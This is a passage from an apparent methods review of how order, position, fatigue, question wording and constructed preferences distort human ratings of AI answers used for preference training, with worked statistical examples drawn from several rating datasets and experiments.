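The 0.033 is the distance from an even split. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so four out of five such studies would detect a real lean of this size. Detecting a lean to 55% would take only about 780 pairs. The NVIDIA dataset is large enough, with thousands of pairs, but its lean is hard to explain because the order was uncontrolled.

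The figure of 1,800 includes only decided pairs, so if a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the study needs 2,250. The figure also applies only if the judgments are independent, and they are not when the same people make many of them. Suppose 36 raters judge 50 pairs each, and any two choices by the same rater have a correlation of just 0.02 in whether she picks the first answer. The required number of decided pairs then nearly doubles, from 1,800 to about 3,600.

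Comparing flip rates also takes a lot of data. To distinguish 25% from 20% with the same power, a researcher would need about 1,100 swapped pairs and 1,100 exact repeats, even if all were independent.

### When the preference forms during the task

So far, d has stood for a preference the rater already had. According to research on constructed preferences, people often have no preference until they are asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

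In other cases people do weigh real considerations, but the form of the question affects which ones they weigh. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Similarly, a rater might pick the short carpet answer in a comparison but give the long one a higher score when she sees each alone. It isn't obvious which judgment, if either, reflects her real preference.

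A preference that someone forms on the spot can still be informative. If a rater picks the short answer in 75% of the settings in which she sees the pair, that is a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. Their concern is that a standard model treats two other cases in the same way: raters who have no preference at all, and raters whose choices follow something the AI system should not learn, such as position. They sort responses into four categories:

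| Category | What the rater is doing | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference | Large swings on content that offers little to prefer | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view from whatever stands out | Ratings that shift with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task or not paying attention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
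| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, which may still be unsettled | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use for training |

The categories range from responses that carry no information about the rater's values to responses that carry a lot, and the first two overlap. Consistency alone can't show where a response falls in this range. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater who makes the same choice only about half the time when comparisons are repeated is probably producing non-attitudes. But if the answers in each repeated pair are nearly equal, a careful rater would also switch about half the time, because she sees little difference between them.

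### The PRISM re-ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their categories to PRISM, a public dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. They received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

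Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 cases in which one person had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart. They kept the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The gaps in these cases ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

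The researchers classified each case by the type of prompt, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. For example, one person gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether people can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. The researchers saw no flaw that could explain the gap, so they called it a non-attitude. Another person gave scores of 90 and 59 to an AI system's suggestion to move on from a discussion of slavery. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the suggestion could seem tactful or evasive. A third person gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, which the researchers attributed to inattention.

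These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how often such cases occur and that other people might classify borderline cases differently. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their categories. But they had used the type of content to classify the cases, so their method partly produced this pattern.

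In some of these cases, the person may have rated the identical replies together rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and the two could sometimes be identical. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical copies of a reply that mentioned tips on "better investing your money". It seems unlikely that such a specific reply came up in two different conversations. If the copies appeared together, she may have scored them differently because she thought she was supposed to choose between them, and the difference would be an effect of the layout rather than a change of mind over time. The layout can't fully explain the reply to "Hello" that one person scored three times, since a single screen would not have shown three answers from one model.

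The broader figures for PRISM are also hard to interpret. In their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues found gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they found such gaps in 55% of 43,933 pairs. They matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, and up to four models answered each opening prompt. The larger set may therefore include many different answers to the same question, which a rater would have good reason to score differently.

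### Consistent answers to different questions

A rater's answers can pass every consistency test and still not measure what the developer intended. Raters who understand "helpful" differently will each be consistent when a question is repeated, when the order of the responses is swapped, and probably when the wording changes slightly. If they disagree about a response, the developer may think they have different values, although they might agree if the question specified which quality to rate.

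Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for differences in how raters understand a question by using differential item functioning, a method from educational and psychological testing. It compares groups of people who respond alike overall and finds items on which they differ. If two groups of raters agree about accuracy and clarity but split on whether a sympathetic answer is helpful, they may understand "helpful" differently, or they may disagree about how much sympathy a good answer needs. To find out, researchers can interview 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgments. A clearer question should fix the problem if it comes from the word, but the disagreement will remain if the raters want different things.

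Consistency tests also miss a halo effect from something like neat formatting, because the effect is the same in both orders and on every repeat. Researchers can detect it only by changing the formatting while keeping the facts the same.

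## Does what a rater reads first count for more?

A rater who sees two answers side by side may read the right one first or jump between them. A dataset can record where each answer appeared without recording the order in which the rater read them. A position effect may therefore come from reading order, from a label such as "Response 1", or from one answer's key being easier to press.

### The lean towards Response 2

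Response 2 won 53.3% of the decided tasks in the NVIDIA data, a lean of about 0.13 in log-odds. If position caused the whole lean, the bonus b in the position model would be -0.13. The short carpet answer, with its lead of 0.8, would then win 66% of the time when shown first and 72% when shown second.

The lean is small but too large to be luck, since with about 7,100 decided tasks, chance alone would usually keep the share within 1.2 percentage points of 50%. Individual raters may have leaned less than the 53.3% suggests, because each result averages three judgments, and averaging magnifies a lean that raters share. If three raters each pick the second of two equally good responses 52.2% of the time, the majority picks it 53.3% of the time.

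Wang and colleagues suggested that the lean toward Response 2 came from recency or from stronger models in second place, and the slight preferences offer a clue to which. Raters found Response 2 slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8%, a gap that accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points by which Response 2 led overall. Response 2 won 55.6% of these close decisions but only 51.6% of the clearer ones.

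This pattern fits recency a little better. Raters had no tie option, so a rater who found two responses equally good still had to pick one, and she may have favored the one she had just read. Stronger models should also have won more of the clear victories, though perhaps not if they were only slightly stronger.

Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Raters gave these scores before choosing, but they had both responses in front of them, so recency could have raised the scores for Response 2 as well. The scores therefore don't clearly favour the explanation about stronger models, even though each score is supposed to describe one response on its own.

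The position model can't distinguish between the two explanations without judgments in the reversed order. Three to five people judged most tasks, so reversing the order for half the raters would have taken little extra work.

### A larger dataset leans both ways

NVIDIA's next dataset makes a general recency effect less likely. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected judgments from more than 6,400 raters on responses by 17 models. They averaged preferences on a scale from -3, for a much better Response 1, to 3, for a much better Response 2. The margins of error below follow from the spread of the preferences and the number of tasks:

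| Data | Tasks | Average preference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NVIDIA data | 9,125 | 0.065 | ±0.035 |
| New data, general | 18,638 | 0.030 | ±0.029 |
| New data, science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | ±0.057 |
| New data, code | 8,857 | -0.128 | ±0.040 |
| New data, multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | ±0.037 |

Raters leaned towards Response 1 on the code tasks and towards Response 2 in the other three groups, so the average across all the new data is close to zero (-0.003). Of these results, only the one for code is far outside its margin of error. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every task as independent even though each rater judged many tasks.

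The code tasks did not lean towards Response 2, as they should have if raters everywhere favoured what they read last. NVIDIA's contractor recruited people with software experience for these tasks, and they may compare code differently from prose, or stronger models may have written more of the first responses to coding prompts. Wang and colleagues again mention both uneven placement and rater bias, and they consider the effect small compared with that of AI raters. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI raters kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped.

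### What happens when the order is random

Programmers at work showed the largest position effect. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that offers two AI-written completions, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and the extension counts the choice as a vote. It places the completions in random order, so neither position gets better code on average. In 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, the top completion won 86% of the time.

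On the same scale as before, that is a bonus of about 1.8 for the top position, about 14 times the size of the lean in the NVIDIA data and in the opposite direction. Pressing Tab is easier than pressing Shift+Tab, and programmers already use Tab to accept a suggestion in tools that offer only one. Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. The median time was 6 seconds before choosing the top completion and 9 seconds before choosing the bottom one, and they thought 6 seconds was too long for an automatic response.

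Six seconds is enough to read one short completion and decide that it is good enough, and the timing data suggest that some people chose the top completion this way, without reading the other. People who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were very similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not. Many votes for the top completion may therefore mean that it was good enough rather than better than the other one. In that sense, what people read first did count for more.

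Paid raters have less reason to stop early, since comparing the answers is their job. The NVIDIA raters also had to score both responses and write down a reason for their choice. The 86% is better evidence about feedback that software collects while people are busy with something else than about paid ratings.

Random order stops a bias this strong from favouring any one model, but the bias still makes differences between models look smaller. Suppose one model's completions lead another's by 0.8, enough to win 69% of the time if position had no effect. With a bonus of 1.8 for the top position, the first model's completions win 93% of the time on top and 27% at the bottom, or 60% overall. A Bradley-Terry model without a position term would estimate their lead at 0.4, half its true size. Chi and colleagues fitted their leaderboard without such a term.

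*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused data from the extension but kept only the votes for the second completion, because people might accept the first without looking at the other. The remaining votes are more likely to reflect a comparison, but the second completion wins in all of them. An AI rater that always picked the second completion would therefore appear to agree perfectly with people unless someone shuffled the pairs again.

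*PARIKSHA* (2024) used a more ordinary rating task, in which people compared AI answers in several languages, and repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped. Evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average and showed no particular preference for Option A or Option B.

That result rules out an effect as large as the one in the code editor, but not one as small as the lean in the NVIDIA data. If fewer than 10% of verdicts change after a swap, position can't shift an answer's chance of winning by more than 10 points on average. In the NVIDIA data, the shift for evenly matched answers is only 6.6 points, from 46.7% in one position to 53.3% in the other. The evaluators could also decline to pick a winner, and did so in 47% of the comparisons in which both answers contained made-up content, so position had less chance to break a tie than in the NVIDIA task.

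*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two randomly placed answers almost exactly half the time. This is evidence against a position effect only if people saw the answers in that random order when they chose. If the pairs were shuffled afterwards, the result would be about 50% however strongly people had favoured one side.

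### Four identical pairs of stockings

A well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, published in 1977, suggests that asking raters whether position influenced them would be of little use. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares who chose each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

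Nisbett and Wilson thought that people might have followed their shopping habits and passed over the stockings they saw first in case something better came later, which would be a kind of recency effect. Later findings on direction are mixed. Nakajima and colleagues mention one replication with mixed results, another in which people favoured the right only when they were short of time, and a study of Californian supermarkets in which shoppers preferred the middle row. In their own count of identical products displayed in two rows in Japanese supermarkets, shoppers took 738 items from the right and 620 from the left.

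They suspect that this has more to do with which hand people use than with where they look. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and other colleagues steered people towards using one hand by fitting a blood-pressure cuff to one arm, then asked them to take goods from shelves of identical items. People using their right hand took 62% of the items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. Reaching for an item is more like pressing Tab than comparing two pages of advice, so neither the size nor the direction of these effects carries over to ratings of AI answers.

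The finding that people don't notice the effect of position may apply better to people who rate AI answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites the stocking experiment as a reason to doubt that raters know why they prefer an answer, and tests a related failure on AI answers. Fifty people each made 20 choices between two answers and then justified them. For four of each person's choices, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Raters did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 cases. One rater had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

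Wu changed the answer after raters had chosen, not the order beforehand, so this is not a position effect. Some raters may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, as 40% of them showed some form of awareness. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may have given them little reason to prefer either answer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat written justifications as a check on position effects, since a rater who picks an answer partly because she read it last can still write a sensible sentence about its accuracy.

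### When researchers control the reading order

Debates between AI systems come closer to a test of reading order, because the judge has to read the speeches in sequence. In this method, two systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective puzzle. Two language models accused different suspects in six alternating speeches, and readers could not skip ahead. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

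Overall, the first speaker won about 61% of the time, even though the second speaker always had the last word. This is surprising under the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that people who judge a few complex items once at the end will give more weight to what they read last. But the first speaker had an advantage besides position, because readers had not seen the story and the opening speech gave them their first account of the crime and the people involved.

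The design can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each. The side accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two. They argue that this balance removes confounding, but it would do so only if the two pairs of stories were equally difficult. Among readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another. If the correct side spoke first in the two easier stories, the same gap could appear with no order effect.

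More readers would not fix this, because 369 people judging four stories still provide only four comparisons between a first and a second speaker. The researchers would need to swap the speaking order within each story and keep the arguments as similar as possible, though rebuttals would have to change to answer what came before them.

### Order within an answer

None of the experiments on pairs moved a sentence within an answer. The NVIDIA researchers, for example, left each answer as the model had written it, so their data can't show whether a mistake lowers a rating more in the first paragraph than in the last. The psychological experiments on first impressions give no clear prediction either.

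One part of the debate study comes somewhat closer to testing this. To see whether readers would stay anchored to what they had learned first, Liu and colleagues rewrote some of the later speeches so that they kept returning to facts from the opening. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side whose speeches were rewritten by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -2.4 to 20.4, so the data are compatible with no effect. They also kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and the rewriting changed how the speeches argued as well as the order of their facts.

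A cleaner experiment would change only the position of one error within an answer. Suppose the long answer about carpet stains wrongly recommends hot water, which can set a stain. One group of raters would see the mistake in the first paragraph, and another would see it in the last. Both groups would compare the answer with the same competing answer, with left-right placement randomized. If the answer wins more often with the mistake at the end, the order of its contents has affected the ratings.

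If an answer wins less often with a mistake at the start than with the same mistake at the end, raters aren't necessarily giving early information more weight. They may be missing the mistake more often when it comes at the end. Suppose the answer wins 20% of the time among raters who notice the mistake and 70% among those who don't. If 90% notice it at the start, the answer wins 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25% of the time. If only 60% notice it at the end, the answer wins 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% of the time. The order effect is 15 points, even though the mistake counts equally against the answer wherever raters notice it.

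After raters choose, the researchers could ask them whether they found any errors. This would help distinguish raters who missed an error from those who found it but gave it less weight. But discarding the raters who missed it would leave groups that are no longer comparable, because people who find an error in the last paragraph are likely to be more careful readers than those who find one in the first.

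The effect of position is harder to test with caveats than with errors, because moving a caveat can change how useful the answer is. For example, a warning to try a carpet cleaner on a hidden patch belongs before the instruction to apply it, because someone who follows the steps as she reads may ruin the carpet before she reaches a warning at the end.

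## Do earlier items change the ratings of later ones?

A rater may judge dozens of items in a session, and the earlier ones may influence how she rates the later ones. Most research on these sequence effects concerns people who label single items, such as tweets or translated sentences. It therefore applies more directly to absolute ratings than to pairwise comparisons, in which both answers follow the same earlier items.

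### Four effects and the patterns they leave

Contrast occurs when a good item raises the standard for the next one, or a bad item lowers it. Assimilation occurs when the rater starts from her previous score and adjusts too little, so a good item raises the next item's score.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a short random sequence should balance out. A rater who expects half of a set of statements to be true, and has just marked three of them true, may lean towards "false" before she reads the fourth. Fatigue, by contrast, builds up over a session whatever the last item was like, and tired or bored raters may settle for any answer that seems good enough.

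| Effect | After a good item or a "yes" | Over a long session |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Lower score, or "no" more likely | No trend if the mix of items stays the same |
| Assimilation | Higher score, or "yes" more likely | No trend if the mix of items stays the same |
| Gambler's fallacy | "No" more likely | No trend |
| Fatigue | No particular change | More careless answers and longer runs of one label |

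Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make a "no" more likely after a "yes". To separate them, a researcher could compare the ratings that follow a barely hateful tweet with those that follow an extremely hateful one, when the rater has called both hateful. Contrast would produce a larger shift toward "no" after the extreme tweet, while the gambler's fallacy would produce the same shift after both.

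### How much a label depends on the one before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these patterns in datasets that online workers had already labelled. Their basic model was

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + error

The regression includes the expert label because a chance streak of true statements would otherwise look like a sequence effect. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ is zero. Assimilation makes it positive, and contrast or the gambler's fallacy makes it negative.

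Two of the tasks had only two possible labels. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they decided which of two events happened first. Across all workers, labels showed no statistically significant dependence on the previous label. After the researchers excluded workers who had given every item the same label, β₁, the change in log-odds, was -0.19 for the first task and -0.51 for the second. If an item has a 50% chance of getting a certain label when the previous item did not get it, then when the previous item did get it, the chance is about 45% in the first task and 37% in the second. The results were similar for workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time.

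A third task is closer to rating AI answers. Workers used a 100-point slider, with almost no guidelines, to score how well machine translations of Spanish news conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. Here a higher score on one item raised the score on the next, which is consistent with assimilation. Each standard deviation increase in the previous score raised the next one by 0.03 standard deviations for reliable workers and by 0.19 for workers who had failed the quality checks.

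The signs may differ because of the response formats. Raters using a slider may adjust from their score for the previous item, while raters choosing between two labels may expect the labels to balance out. In a fourth task, workers scored news headlines for six emotions, and none showed a significant dependence. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this is because six other ratings came between any two scores for the same emotion, though the dataset was also small.

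To see how much the dependence could matter, they sorted the translations by the score of the one before. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. If a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on the slider, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points. Giving each worker a separate random order would make the bias vary between workers, so that it averages out.

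The gap is larger than the regression implies. In a bell-shaped distribution, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the regression used the average score from at least 15 workers in place of an expert score. That average included any bias the workers shared, so the regression could not detect it. Alternatively, the sentences that happened to follow good translations may have been slightly better themselves. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings of the same sentences in a different order.

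Among reliable workers, the dependence on earlier items fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence set to 0.015 in the last third. This is more consistent with people learning to use the scale than with fatigue, and it suggests that early ratings in a session are the least trustworthy.

### Milder tweets first, or more hateful ones

A more direct test is to vary what raters see beforehand. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, presented preliminary results from 1,007 people who each labelled 20 tweets. Raters called a middle group of tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. The gap is large and in the direction a contrast effect would produce, but the presentation doesn't include a margin of error.

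Long runs of similar items probably produce much stronger contrast than a single earlier item does. In a shuffled set, a mild item soon follows a harsh one, and their effects on later ratings partly cancel. Grouping prompts by topic or by how dangerous they are makes these effects less likely to cancel. Grouping might help raters apply a policy consistently, but it could also make a moderately harmful answer look acceptable after twenty much worse ones.

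### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, tested whether people's judgments shift over a session. In their data, 908 people each judged whether up to 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, for a total of 44,550 judgments of 3,000 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be called hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

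Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause. A tired rater might answer "no" to hate speech by default, since only a "yes" requires a reason. But contrast with earlier tweets could also build up over a session. Raters called more than half of these tweets offensive, so by the fortieth tweet an ordinary insult may have seemed mild.

The researchers could not test these explanations because each batch's tweets, though randomly ordered, appeared in the same order for all 15 people who labelled them. They acknowledge that the downward trend could therefore come partly from milder tweets happening to land near the end.

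Chance in which tweets appeared early or late could explain more of the trend than the published margins of error imply. Those margins are about what one would get by treating all 44,550 judgments as independent, but only 60 different tweets ever appeared in each position. If the share of raters who call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, chance could easily tilt the trend by 3 points in either direction. The 2.8-point drop for hate speech is within that range, while the 4.5-point drop for offensive language is harder to explain by chance.

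The researchers also used five versions of the task, which arranged the two questions differently. They tested for a trend in each of the two labels in each version. All ten trends were downward and five were significant, but the pattern of significant results did not match any explanation they had considered.

### Fatigue over weeks

Annotators have more time to tire in longer projects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing.

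Runs of the same label also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot. The evidence is weak, because randomly shuffling labels in the final dataset's proportions would produce average runs of about 1.6 without any fatigue. A change in the mix of tweets, or assimilation, could also lengthen the runs.

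The students worked faster as the project went on, but the biggest increase in speed came well before the biggest drop in agreement. Scheduling predicted agreement better than speed did. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students spread the later batches over more days, partly because of tests and deadlines.

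Three people working separately would rarely stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets. The students may have sat together during the early batches, and perhaps discussed hard cases, even though the software hid their labels from each other. In that case, some of the decline would come from the end of shared sessions, not growing tiredness.

### Two questions about one item

Earlier questions about the same item can also affect its ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters in a 2022 experiment with 20 tweets called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. Question order may not explain the whole 7.3-point gap, because the two versions also differed in which answers led to a second question.

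Eckman and colleagues show in their presentation that raters who started with the hate speech question saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no", while raters who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes". Raters could therefore finish fastest by calling a tweet hate speech in the first version, or by calling it not offensive in the second. The second version also gave raters no way to label a tweet as hateful but not offensive.

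The other percentages fit this explanation. Raters put 35.4% of tweets in the offensive category in the first version and 33.8% in the second. That leaves 18% of tweets in neither category in the first version and 27% in the second, where answering "no" saved work.

Kern and colleagues later asked both questions about every tweet, using the 3,000 tweets described above. Raters called 29.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. The researchers report this difference as significant, but with about 9,000 labels in each version, chance alone could produce a gap of 1.3 points even if every label were independent. Question order made almost no difference to the offensive label. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the skipped questions, although the tweets had also changed.

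In two other versions, raters judged their whole batch of tweets for either hate speech or offensive language, then went through the same tweets again for the other. They labeled 33.5% of tweets as hate speech when they judged it first and 31.8% when they judged it second. For offensive language, the figures were 59.0% and 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue, but an insult may also be less shocking on a second reading.

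Forms for rating AI answers can create similar shortcuts. For example, if a rater has to write an explanation only when she marks an answer inaccurate, she can save time by marking it accurate. Requiring an explanation in both cases would remove the shortcut without changing the order of the questions.

### First impressions of an AI system

A few early successes or failures by an AI system might also change how much a rater trusts it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure an AI system had supposedly extracted from each one was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

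For half of the workers, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone. Workers who saw the early errors did not catch meaningfully more of the later errors or reject meaningfully more of the correct figures, as they should have if early mistakes made them suspicious. Overall accuracy on the last seven was also about the same in both groups.

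This is good evidence against a large effect of early errors in a short factual task. But workers could lose trust only over mistakes they noticed, and they made the right decision on about two-thirds of the last seven tables. They caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The software also did not record the order of the last seven tables, so Beck and colleagues could not check whether each decision depended on the one before.

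The experiment did support the idea that people avoid extra work. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the workers who only had to mark figures wrong.

Workers' existing attitudes mattered more than the first three tables. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. A rater may form her first impression of an AI system long before her first session, and shuffling the items would not change that impression.

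### When both answers share a history

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two AI answers. There, the rater brings the same history to both answers, so some of its effects should cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model vary with the rater's state, such as mood or tiredness. Only the difference between the two scores still matters.

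The short carpet answer has a score of 1.2 and the long one has a score of 0.4. If contrast with a run of excellent answers makes the rater stricter and lowers both scores by 0.5, her absolute ratings would be distorted, but the difference between the scores is still 0.8 and she still picks the short answer 69% of the time.

The effect of earlier items does not cancel out if it changes one answer's score more than the other's. A tired rater might lose patience with long answers, lowering the long answer's score to 0 but leaving the short answer's unchanged. The short answer's chance of winning then rises to 77%. If many raters are tired by the end of a session, their comparisons at that point will favour short answers, whichever side those answers are on. Fatigue could also make raters less attentive to any difference between answers. If it halves the gap in scores to 0.4, the short answer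 wins 60% of the time, so the preference for it is weaker but not reversed.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on stressful or distressing work, which might change what raters reward. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. The model shows which effects would remain in a comparison, but not whether they occur.

Earlier choices can also affect which side a rater picks. Someone who has chosen the left answer four times in a row may feel that the right one is due. Among the tasks Mathur and colleagues studied, negative dependence was strongest in the one most similar in form to a pairwise comparison, deciding which of two events happened first. But *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (2016) reports that in simple perceptual choices, people were more often right when the correct choice matched their previous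 one, which suggests a pull towards repetition. If answers are randomly assigned to sides, either tendency adds noise to the comparisons without favouring one kind of answer.

Developers can easily spot extreme repetition. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, discarded raters who picked the same side in almost all of 200 comparisons. This check would miss a rater who alternated between sides because she expected each to win about equally often.

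Some tasks ask raters to score each answer before comparing the two. The answers then no longer have the same items before them, because the rater scores the second after the first. Assimilation would pull the second score towards the first and make the answers look more alike, while contrast would push the scores apart. A rater who can see both answers throughout may be less susceptible to either effect, since she can go back and revise the first score.

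*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether when students first saw a project affected how they later compared it with others. Students graded a series of projects and then compared the ones they had graded equally. They showed no significant tendency to prefer projects they had seen earlier or later (p = 0.39). Such a test requires a record of what each person saw and when. Preference datasets sometimes include timestamps, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets usually don't record the rater's earlier items, breaks or time on task.

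## Does wording change the rating when the substance stays the same?

Framing effects depend on the wording of the question a rater answers or the material she judges, while order effects depend on when or where she sees something.

### Lives saved and lean beef

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. A large replication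 project called Many Labs reproduced the effect in 2014, at about half its original size.

Attribute framing is a closer model of rating AI answers than the disease problem is, because raters rarely choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In attribute framing, people judge a thing after one of its qualities is described in positive or negative terms. In 1988, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth described the same ground beef as "75% lean" to some people and "25% fat" to others. The people who read "75% lean" rated the beef as better tasting and less greasy. The difference was smaller among people who tasted the beef.

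An AI answer also has several qualities, and its wording describes some of them. A rater who can run the code in an answer has evidence besides the description, like the people who tasted the beef, but a rater reading about an operation's success rate usually has only the description.

Wording can also carry real information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it started out full, and that listeners infer this from the wording. A rater who prefers an answer that recommends a "90% effective" treatment over one that mentions a "10% failure rate" may reasonably be guessing that the first writer thinks more highly of the treatment. The two answers may therefore give different advice even though their numbers are the same.

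### Changing the question in a driving game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on the effect of the question raters are asked, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tested whether the design of a rating task could make people's choices better fit the training algorithm's assumptions.

The participants compared short drives, most of them three moves long, in a simple computer game. A vehicle moves around a grid, and each move subtracts one point, or two on brick roads. Driving over a coin adds one point, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Participants learned these values before they judged any drives.

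One natural way to compare such drives is to add up the points each one earned, which researchers call its partial return. Another is to measure how far each one fell short of the best possible play, which they call its regret. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people use partial return. Either quantity can replace the scores in a formula like Bradley-Terry.

Suppose one drive collects coins on two of its three squares but heads away from the destination, so it earns 2 - 3 = -1. The other heads straight for the destination without coins and earns -3. If raters go by points, the formula gives the first drive an 88% chance of winning. But the first vehicle now has to turn back, and if it returns the way it came, collecting the same coins again, the whole detour leaves it two points behind the direct route. If raters go by regret, its chance of winning is therefore 12%. An algorithm that assumes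 the wrong comparison would greatly overestimate how much people care about coins.

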